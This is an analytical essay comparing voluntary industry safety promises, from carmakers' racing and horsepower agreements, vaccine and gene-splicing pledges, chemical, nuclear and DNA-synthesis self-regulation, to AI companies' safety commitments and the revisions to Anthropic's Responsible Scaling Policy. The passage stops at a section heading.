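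Rotella, in *GM's Infamous Racing Ban of 1963*, traces the carmakers' 1957 agreement to stop racing to Harlow Curtice, the president of General Motors (GM). In February, Curtice suggested to the Automobile Manufacturers Association that its members play down performance before the federal government limited it. On 6 June they voted unanimously to stop entering races and advertising speed. Time reported a more selfish motive, that the companies were tired of paying for an expensive contest. Each probably wanted to spend less on racing, but did not want to stop while the others continued.

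The official teams closed at once. John Holman of the Ford team said he was closing up the shop, according to Speed Sport's *NASCAR In 1957* (2023), but the drivers kept the cars. Anyone could see from the advertisements which make had won, but finding out who had paid for the engine was much harder. Within months companies were secretly supplying parts to favoured private racers. By June 1962 Holman had long been running an unofficial Ford team with a partner, and Sports Illustrated's *Scorecard* (1962) named similar arrangements at Pontiac, Chevrolet and Plymouth.

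Ford also found a way round the resolution. In 1961 it bought Autolite, a spark plug maker with a $2 million racing programme. Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, reasoned that the resolution did not cover a supplier. Two months later he became president of the association that had passed it. In June 1962 he withdrew Ford from the agreement, saying that some car divisions, including Ford's own, had interpreted it "more and more freely", according to Speed Sport's *NASCAR In 1962* (2023). Pontiac and Chevrolet were winning most races by then, so Ford had a commercial reason to compete openly. Chrysler left immediately afterwards.

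GM stayed in, and in January 1963 it ordered its divisions to end their racing programmes. One engineer remembered that anyone who disobeyed would be fired. GM had more to fear from the government than Ford did, because it sold more cars than all its American competitors together and worried about being broken up. The order did not end all of Chevrolet's racing work, though. It stopped production of the Corvette Grand Sport after only five cars, but two went to private teams. Chevrolet later took those two back and improved them for a race meeting in the Bahamas that December, according to Revs Institute's *1963 Chevrolet Corvette Grand Sport*.

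The resolution closed the official teams and changed the advertising for a few years. It probably did little for safety on ordinary roads, because it did not limit how powerful cars could be. EBSCO, a reference publisher, notes that engines kept getting bigger and stronger into the early 1960s.

### Japan's limit of 280 horsepower

Japanese carmakers later agreed to limit engine power. From about 1989, Toyota, Nissan, Honda, Mazda, Mitsubishi and Subaru kept the stated output of their cars to 280 metric horsepower (276 in British and American units), according to Engineering Community's *15 Years at 276 HP*. They wanted to reduce road accidents and avoid stricter government rules, according to Benecar's *The ‘Gentleman's Agreement’*. The agreement was unwritten, and most accounts of it come from car enthusiasts, so its details are less certain than those of the other four agreements.

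Ordinary cars had far less power than the limit allowed, so it mattered only for a few of the fastest models. Their makers seem to have kept to it mainly in the figures they advertised. Garage Dreams' *Why Are Japanese Cars Limited To 276hp?* reports that tests of Nissan's R34 Skyline GT-R generally found 330 to 340 horsepower. A difference of 20 percent or more is hard to explain by owners' modifications or variations in test equipment. By understating its figures, a company could sell a faster car without openly breaking the agreement, and rivals had little reason to complain if they were doing the same.

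The dates suggest that the agreement ended in an orderly way, though enthusiasts usually say that Honda broke it with its 300-horsepower Legend. A post in a 2004 forum thread, *Since the gentlemens agreement has expired*, relays a Japanese newspaper report from June 2004 that the manufacturers' association had decided to end the limit. In July the association's head, Itaru Koeda, publicly called for it to end, according to The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History*. Honda launched the Legend on 7 October (Honda, 2004). Developing a car takes years, so Honda may have been planning to exceed the limit before the association gave it up, but it seems to have waited for the association's permission.

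Foreign competition was the main pressure on the agreement. By the early 2000s, European and American companies, which had not joined, were selling increasingly powerful rivals to Japan's sports cars, according to Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman’s Agreement Explained*. Koeda gave a different reason, saying that the association had found no link between speed and road deaths, a conclusion it had an interest in reaching. And if the fastest cars exceeded the limit all along, accident records can't show how a limit that companies followed would have affected road deaths.

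### Twenty carmakers and automatic brakes

In 2016, 20 carmakers that together sold more than 99 percent of new cars in the United States agreed to add a technology, automatic emergency braking, rather than give one up. The system uses sensors such as radar and cameras to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The carmakers negotiated the agreement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the country, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They promised to make the brakes standard on virtually all light vehicles by September 2022 and on heavier pickups and vans by September 2025, according to IIHS (2016).

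Each company had to report its progress every year in a public government file until it reached 95 percent. These are some of the results, from updates by NHTSA and from IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023):

| Light vehicles with the brakes, year to August | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
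|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Toyota | 56% | 90% | 92% | 97% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Ford | 1% | 6% | 65% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| General Motors | 20% | 24% | 29% | 58% | 73% | 98% |
| Stellantis (earlier Fiat Chrysler) | 6% | 10% | 10% | 43% | 96% | 96% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 75% | 99% |

All 20 companies met the automatic braking target for light vehicles in the production year that began in September 2022. They later met the target that included heavier vehicles, with Stellantis last, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

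Some carmakers would have fitted automatic braking without a promise. Tesla had met the commitment by 2017, and Toyota had nearly met it in 2018. The law scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst point out that carmakers had come to compete on safety, and that IIHS already required automatic braking for its top safety award. They argue in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) that even many of NHTSA's binding rules only spread technology that companies were already adopting. A carmaker that broke the promise would have saved the cost of the equipment but lost a selling point and appeared at the bottom of a public list.

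The promise probably made more difference to the slower companies. Stellantis more than doubled its share of vehicles with the brakes in the year before the deadline, and GM went from 73 to 98 percent in the deadline year. GM's heavier vehicles are the best evidence of what it would have done without the promise. They had no target of their own, because a company could meet the later deadline by equipping 95 percent of all its vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. In 2023 only 6 percent of GM's heavier vehicles had the brakes, while nearly all its light ones did. Buyers of large pickups may care less about safety awards, so the promise may not explain the whole difference.

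The required brakes were also weak. A car passed if it could slow itself by 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by 5 miles an hour in both. Associated Press' *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (2016) reports that Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said this was too low to save many lives, if any. IIHS at first expected the promise to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, and later raised these estimates to 42,000 and 20,000. Ditlow and IIHS could both be right, because low-speed collisions seldom kill anyone. But IIHS was judging an agreement it had helped to negotiate, and the benefit depends on how many cars would have had the brakes anyway.

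In 2016 officials thought a legal requirement could not take effect before 2025, about three years after the promised date. The government issued its final rule in 2024 and gave most carmakers until 2029 to comply. In November 2026 it proposed giving them another two years because current systems still struggled at high speeds and in poor light, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that safety campaigners called the proposed delay unnecessary. The rule requires far more than the promise did, including that a car avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in the dark. The promise therefore brought weaker automatic braking at least seven years sooner than the rule. It may also have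 made a strict rule seem less urgent, though nobody can say how quickly the government would have acted without it.

### Nine vaccine companies before an election

On 8 September 2020 the heads of nine companies developing covid vaccines, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, jointly promised to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a large, final-stage (Phase 3) trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Dyer, in *Covid-19*, describes this as a promise not to give in to political pressure. President Trump had said he was optimistic that a vaccine would be ready by the election on 3 November. The head of the FDA, Stephen Hahn, had just said that the agency might accept an application before Phase 3 was complete.

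The companies were mostly promising to do what they were already doing. Pfizer and Moderna had begun their Phase 3 trials, and Johnson & Johnson was preparing one, according to SouthGATV's *9 vaccine makers sign safety pledge in race for Covid-19 vaccine*. Companies sought at least 30,000 volunteers. Insurance Journal's *9 Coronavirus Vaccine Developers Pledge to Uphold Scientific Safety Standards* (2020) called the pledge an unusual promise to "play by well-established rules."

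But the rules had become less certain, and the pledge ruled out the early authorisation that Hahn had left open. He said in remarks quoted by the Star-Telegram (2020) that it was up to the developer to apply. If no company applied early, the FDA would have nothing to authorise early, however much pressure it was under. Each company also had some assurance that the others would not get ahead by applying early. The pledge was also meant to reassure the public, according to WITF's *9 drugmakers sign safety pledge in rush to develop coronavirus vaccine* (2020), and companies needed the public's trust to get people vaccinated.

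Some developers elsewhere moved sooner. Russia had already approved the Gamaleya Institute's vaccine without waiting for Phase 3 results, and neither Gamaleya nor China's Sinovac signed the pledge, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nine Biopharma Companies Sign Pledge To Safely Develop & Deploy A COVID-19 Vaccine*. China had allowed emergency use of three vaccines in late-stage trials, according to BGR. Early use was therefore possible if a government wanted it, but these cases are weaker evidence of what Pfizer or Moderna would have done under the FDA.

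The pledge held, although the companies were seldom tempted to break it. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech applied to the FDA on 20 November, and Moderna applied ten days later, all with Phase 3 results. By then they had kept the pledge for less than three months. Applying early might have gained a company a few weeks' lead, but the FDA would have known and could have rejected the application. Many doctors and patients might also have refused the vaccine.

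### The pause on gene splicing

In 1974 scientists, rather than companies, agreed to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms. That July a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and adding DNA from viruses that might cause cancer. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The pause lasted about seven months and seems to have held.

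Scientists who broke the agreement might have made a discovery before their rivals, but they could get credit for it only by publishing, which would have revealed the breach to the colleagues and funders their careers depended on. But a secret racing programme could help sell cars without anyone learning who had paid for it.

The pause stopped work that the researchers would otherwise have done. Together with the rules that followed, it probably delayed research by no more than two or three years. The researchers still pursued commercial uses. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and one of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

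That year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the ideas from Asilomar into detailed guidelines. At first these bound only research the NIH funded, and later they also covered work funded by other federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). A company that used its own money could legally ignore them. In 1977 officials recommended a law to cover private research, but Congress did not pass one.

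The new companies had reasons to follow the guidelines anyway. They hired scientists from universities that had to follow the guidelines, they would need government approval for their drugs, and an accident would have revived calls for a law. From 1980 they could voluntarily submit their plans to the NIH, and some did. There is much less evidence about what happened inside their laboratories. The historian Robin Scheffler, quoted in OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom*, says Asilomar did not settle the question of safety. Standards for industry came later in the 1970s, beginning with local rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents wanted biotechnology firms to be good neighbours.

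*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) uses the history of the guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate themselves. The pause supports this argument well. After 1976, however, scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants, and companies in Cambridge were accountable to the city.

### What separated the promises that held

| | Racing (1957) | Engine power (about 1989) | Brakes (2016) | Vaccines (2020) | Gene splicing (1974) |
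|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined | American carmakers | Six Japanese carmakers | 20 carmakers | Nine companies | Leading biologists |
| What they promised | No racing or speed advertising | No more than 280 metric horsepower | Brakes on nearly all light vehicles by September 2022 | No application before Phase 3 results | To postpone the riskiest experiments |
| How a breach would show | Advertisements were public, secret funding was not | Only by testing the car | Yearly public figures | An application to the regulator | A published paper |
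| What a breach would earn | Wins that sold cars | Prestige and sales | The cost of the equipment | Perhaps a few weeks' lead | Scientific credit |
| How long it held | Months in practice, five years officially | 15 years officially, less in practice | Until every company met the target | Until the trials had results | About seven months |
| What ended it | Ford left and Chrysler followed | The association dropped it | Companies finished the job | Companies finished the trials | New safety rules |
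| What it probably changed | Advertising and official teams | Mainly the stated figures | How soon the slower companies acted | The option of applying early | The timing of some experiments |

The promises about racing and engine power had no end date. Members had to keep them even in seasons when a rival was winning, and under new managers who had not made them. In the other three, people agreed to wait for a particular result or reach a target by a fixed date. A company is more likely to accept a disadvantage if it knows when the disadvantage will end.

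Members could also break the promises about racing and power while appearing to keep them. Their brochures and lists of entrants seemed to comply, but their engines and payments did not match. Rivals in Detroit knew roughly what was happening and responded by cheating too, much as players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to copy a rival's unsafe move. Public evidence, such as the yearly braking figures, also lets customers and regulators respond, and they have no reason to cheat.

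Five cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, especially since the promises that held were also less tempting to break. Most of the vaccine companies and many of the carmakers gave up very little. A promise to install a device that protects other people but annoys the buyer would be a harder test. Mashaw and Harfst's example is a device that disables a driver's phone while the car is moving, which they doubt would spread unless the law required it.

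Only the Japanese carmakers' agreement ended partly because of rivals that had not signed. It lasted 15 years, and by then foreign companies were selling the kind of cars that the Japanese companies had promised not to advertise. The braking agreement included almost every company that sold cars in the United States. The vaccine pledge and the gene-splicing pause left some people out, but both ended within months, before outsiders could gain much at the expense of those who had waited.

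## What makes an industry's promise bind?

The carmakers that gave up racing in 1957 and those that capped engine power around 1989 both hoped to keep their governments from writing stricter rules. Industries often regulate themselves for this reason, because customers seldom pay extra for a company's concern for strangers. But an industry that only wants to avoid a law has no reason to do more than is needed to avoid it.

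### Just enough to prevent a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model how much such an industry will do voluntarily. The firms first decide how much to clean up. The public then decides whether to spend money and effort campaigning for a law. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule.

As an invented example, suppose a strict law would be worth $50 million to the public, and a campaign for it would cost $30 million and always succeed. If the industry does nothing, people campaign and end up $20 million better off. If the industry voluntarily provides $20 million of the benefit, a law would add only $30 million. The campaign would cost that much, so people have no reason to start one. They are as well off as if they had campaigned and won, and the industry avoids most of the cost of the law and all the cost of lobbying against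 it.

If people could organise more easily and a campaign cost only $10 million, the industry would have to provide $40 million. If a campaign cost more than $50 million, nobody would start one and the industry could safely do nothing. How much the industry provides therefore depends on how easily its opponents can organise as well as on how much harm it causes.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this on American releases of toxic chemicals. Firms cut releases more where more people belonged to conservation groups, as the model predicts if such groups make campaigning easier. The evidence is suggestive, but places with many conservationists may also have stricter inspectors or newspapers that expose polluters, and firms may have been responding to those.

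*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), a later model, however, finds that self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but also leads to delay.

The public in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model also knows how much the firms have done, but real people may notice only which firms have signed up. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked voters, environmental activists and government officials how strongly they supported strict laws, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then described a voluntary programme and asked again. In different versions, either all companies or only half had joined, and the programme promised containers with either 70 or 30 percent recycled content.

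Malhotra (2019) summarises simulations, based on survey answers, in which support for regulation depended more on how many companies joined a voluntary programme than on how strict its rules were. Supporters of regulation dominated in 68 percent of cases when the industry did nothing, 16 percent when every company joined a weak programme, and 4 percent when every company joined a strict one. Strict rules that only half the industry adopted made little difference.

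By these figures, an industry can get about four fifths of the political benefit from a weak promise, as long as everyone signs it. A trade association therefore has a reason to ask little of its members so that none refuses. However, participants in the experiments were reacting to short descriptions. In a real dispute, campaigners would presumably point out how weak the promise was.

### Responsible Care

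In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. American chemical companies were already unpopular, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of them fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless company's failings hurt careful companies too.

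In October 1989 the members of the chemical industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 practices for preventing accidents, reducing pollution and dealing with neighbours. The codes required companies to have programmes but not to reach any particular result. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose by how much and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a yearly assessment of their own company's progress, and no outsider had to check it.

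*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's members with non-members, using the toxic-release reports that manufacturers must send to the federal government. The study covered about 1,500 firms and 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Large and well-known firms were more likely to join. So were firms that polluted more than similar firms did, because they had the most to gain from the programme's good name.

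Members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the companies outside it. When they looked only at how firms changed after joining or leaving, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but few firms had done either. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

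Firms that join may also find it harder to clean up for other reasons. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this partly by using the circumstances of each firm's other plants. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme, while the average plant in the sample was reducing its pollution by 4 percent a year. In an earlier draft, they had found increases of 7 to 9 percent, and only in some versions of the analysis, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They did not find in either the draft or the published paper that the programme reduced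 pollution on average.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got the opposite result for accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimate that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent.

The two-thirds estimate needs caution because it depends on a correction for the kind of firm that joins. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The correction implies that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but perhaps far fewer than two thirds of those that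 would otherwise have happened.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between the two results to the cost of keeping each promise. Preventing an accident saves a company money on liability and insurance, and often requires more attention from managers rather than new equipment. Workers want it too. Cutting pollution can mean redesigning a production line, and companies got little in return when the law did not restrict the chemical. The companies therefore seem to have kept the part of the promise that saved them money.

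Outsiders had meanwhile found it hard to check on members. In 1992 a campaign organisation telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about a tenth of the plants answered all nine, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the campaigners repeated their test two years later, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the information.

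From 2005, every member needed a certificate from an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li and colleagues, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. The auditors certified a company's management practices, so a plant could pass without polluting any less.

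### The nuclear operators' institute

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the companies that ran America's other reactors feared that one more accident at any plant could shut down all of their reactors. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every nuclear utility joined. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation.

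The institute sends inspectors, some of them on loan from other utilities, to watch a plant's staff at work and grade the plant. The grades are not public, but chief executives hear them in front of one another at a yearly meeting. An executive with a bad grade faces peers whose own businesses his plant is endangering. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership in the institute and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

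If a utility still does nothing, the institute can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, the institute has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

In December 1984 the inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, and described the problems as longstanding, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix them. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both working reactors to shut down. Operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls.

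Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* quotes the institute's president, Zack Pate, who called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation." When the institute's staff returned in October, they found the company had done little to hold its senior managers responsible. Pate pressed the matter with the company's leadership, and in early 1988 its president resigned and its chief executive retired early. Peer pressure had failed to correct the plant for more than two years, but became much more effective once the regulator had closed the reactors.

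American plants became more reliable after 1979, and none has had a meltdown since. It is hard to say how much of this the institute achieved. Every utility joined at about the same time, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention as a reason for studying the chemical industry instead. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident. And the utilities hardly competed, because most sold electricity in separate territories at prices that state regulators set, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a careless one.

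Critics also doubted that the regulator was much of a threat. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself." If the critics were right, the institute may deserve more of the credit than Rees gives it, or the industry may have been lucky. But the NRC shut down Peach Bottom in 1987, which suggests that it would at least act against flagrant misconduct.

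### DNA made to order

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. Nearly all of it is harmless, but some sequences could help a customer make a dangerous virus or toxin. In 2009 five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check their customers and the sequences they ordered. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's capacity.

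Screening takes time and money, because a specialist must examine the orders that the software flags. As DNA gets cheaper, that expense becomes a larger part of the price. A company outside the consortium can skip the checks, charge less, deliver faster and ask customers fewer questions.

The market share of 80 percent also makes the protection look better than it is, because a customer who wants dangerous DNA can choose a supplier that does not check. One careless company can therefore undo much of what the others achieve. By contrast, if companies responsible for 80 percent of an industry's pollution cut theirs by half, total pollution falls by 40 percent.

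When researchers placed test orders that thorough screening should have stopped, most suppliers filled them, including some members of the consortium. Several companies that screen have asked governments to make screening compulsory, which would remove the advantage of not screening.

### Six conditions, and a case against each

These programmes suggest six conditions that might make a promise bind. Because the programmes differ in several of these conditions at once, it is hard to tell which ones mattered.

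| | Responsible Care | Nuclear institute | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | About 180 members in the late 1990s, many firms outside | A few dozen utilities, all members | A few large suppliers, many small ones |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Moderate |
| Outside inspection | Not required until 2005 | Regular plant visits | No routine inspection by outsiders |
| Penalties | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Bad grades, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | Loss of membership |
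| Insurers or buyers who insist | Insurance savings from fewer accidents | An insurer that requires membership | Some buyers |
| Regulatory threat | Strong after Bhopal | A regulator able to close plants | Weak in most countries |

A small group should find it easier to keep a promise, because its members can watch one another and a large member may gain enough to bear more than its share of the cost. King and Lenox give the example of Du Pont, which had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that joining was worthwhile even if others cheated. They also note that studies of this theory have produced conflicting results, so the evidence is weak. Detroit's racing agreement had only a handful of members, yet they began cheating within months.

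There is better evidence that a shared reputation brings firms together. Nash finds that trade associations' environmental codes emerged only in industries the public considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. That gives firms a reason to join but also to leave the work to others. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified such collective action problems in Responsible Care. The programme's record on pollution counts against relying on reputation alone. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members by changing public opinion of the industry while its conduct stays the same.

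The evidence on outside inspection is mixed. The institute's inspectors recognised Peach Bottom's decline more than two years before the shutdown, but the certificates that Responsible Care required from 2005 made no measurable difference. The institute's staff watched people run a reactor, while the chemical industry's auditors checked whether a company had the right procedures. Inspecting results would probably do more than inspecting procedures, though none of these studies tested that directly.

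King and Lenox concluded that a programme probably needs penalties, imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge each firm. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King later listed impartial checks and pressure from governments or campaigners among the features that successful programmes share. The evidence for penalties is moderate. King and Lenox's conclusion fits the contrast between chemicals and nuclear power, as well as Han and colleagues' simulations of pledges, but nobody has compared similar programmes with and without penalties. Chemical accidents apparently fell before Responsible Care had expelled anyone, which suggests that penalties are not always necessary. Firms need less pressure to keep a promise that saves them money.

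Buyers can make a voluntary standard almost impossible to ignore. Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, describes American gas utilities that generally refused to install or service appliances without a certificate from the gas industry's laboratories. Large retailers such as J. C. Penney wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders. A manufacturer that ignored these standards had few ways to reach customers. This is good evidence about household appliances, where the buyer shares the danger, but the book describes the pressure from buyers without measuring its effect. Buyers of DNA have less reason to insist on screening, since it mainly protects other people. Insurers have a more direct stake, but operators at Peach Bottom slept on duty even though the plant was insured, which counts against relying on insurers.

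Of the ways to get an industry to make a promise, a credible threat of regulation has the strongest evidence behind it. That evidence comes from the figures on toxic releases, the history of the nuclear institute and several of the carmakers' agreements. There is weaker evidence that such a threat makes firms keep their promises, and an agreement on carbon dioxide from European cars suggests that it doesn't.

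In 1994 Europe's environment ministers asked the European Commission to study whether new cars could average 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. *Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) reconstructs the industry's response from the private archives of the French carmaker PSA. In 1995 the European carmakers' association settled on a 15 percent cut by 2005, which it would present to officials in private as the most the industry could manage. Germany's carmakers had publicly promised a 25 percent cut that year, though from an earlier starting point. The companies were divided, since Daimler-Benz's cars emitted about 35 percent more than PSA's.

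In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to cut new cars' average emissions to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. According to Milor, the companies accepted this as a lesser evil than a binding directive, which the European Parliament could have made stricter. They missed the target, but the European Union didn't pass a binding law until 2009, 11 years after the promise. The law fined companies whose cars emitted too much.

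## Have AI companies kept their safety promises under competition?

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises at the White House. These included testing powerful new models before release, letting outside experts take part in the testing, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what each major model could do. Nine more companies joined later. The promises set no minimum amount of testing and carried no penalties.

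In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to say what level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. This promise made no exception for what competitors might do, but each company could choose its own level.

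Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that have since done the same. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, produced a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

### What the scores measure

In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues checked how well companies had kept the White House promises. They divided the eight promises into specific actions and gave each company credit for those it had publicly disclosed. The 16 companies averaged just over half the available marks. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent, and Apple, which joined last, got 13 percent.

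Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that a company had disclosed nothing that counted. It may still have excellent security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves.

Two assessments from December 2025 are newer but measure different things. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, had a panel of experts grade eight developers on their safety practices in general. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five some form of D. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from older dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent, and hardly any company had specified the level of capability at which it would stop development.

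Public documents don't reliably show whether a company has kept promises about its internal work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give research on controlling very advanced AI a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team doing this research never received anything close to that share. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Outsiders can't check such a claim without the company's computing records. The company with the best score for disclosure was also the one whose staff complained most publicly about rushed safety work.

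### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, divided safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards ready. If they were not ready, it would pause training or delay release. Williams and Freund found only one exception in this version, for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

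The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, had a wider exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

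Anthropic kept many of the smaller promises. A review of the first year (Anthropic, 2026) found only minor lapses, such as completing a set of tests three days late. In May 2025 the company introduced its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions about biology, although it was not certain its model needed them.

Anthropic also removed some requirements shortly before it would have had to meet them. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May, the month it introduced the third level, it stopped requiring that level's security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it hard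 to tell whether Anthropic had changed its mind about the danger or about how much it was willing to do to meet its own standard.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The difference is largest for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a system make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not steal or misuse it. Anthropic itself promises to research better security, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models and safeguards, and publish the results. It says it can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own.

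Anthropic described this as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

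The company also gave practical reasons. It had hoped that a model reaching a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but Anthropic (2026) found that its tests often could not show whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Some safeguards it might need later were also beyond any single company. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

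Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could trigger a pause. This is a good criticism, but it also suggests that outsiders had less reason to rely on the old policy than they thought.

Williams and Freund also point out that under the second version, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and might relax them if rivals were careless. Anthropic now starts with weaker promises about future models and strengthens them if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. The change did not remove any safeguard already in place.

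### Three promises that depend on rivals

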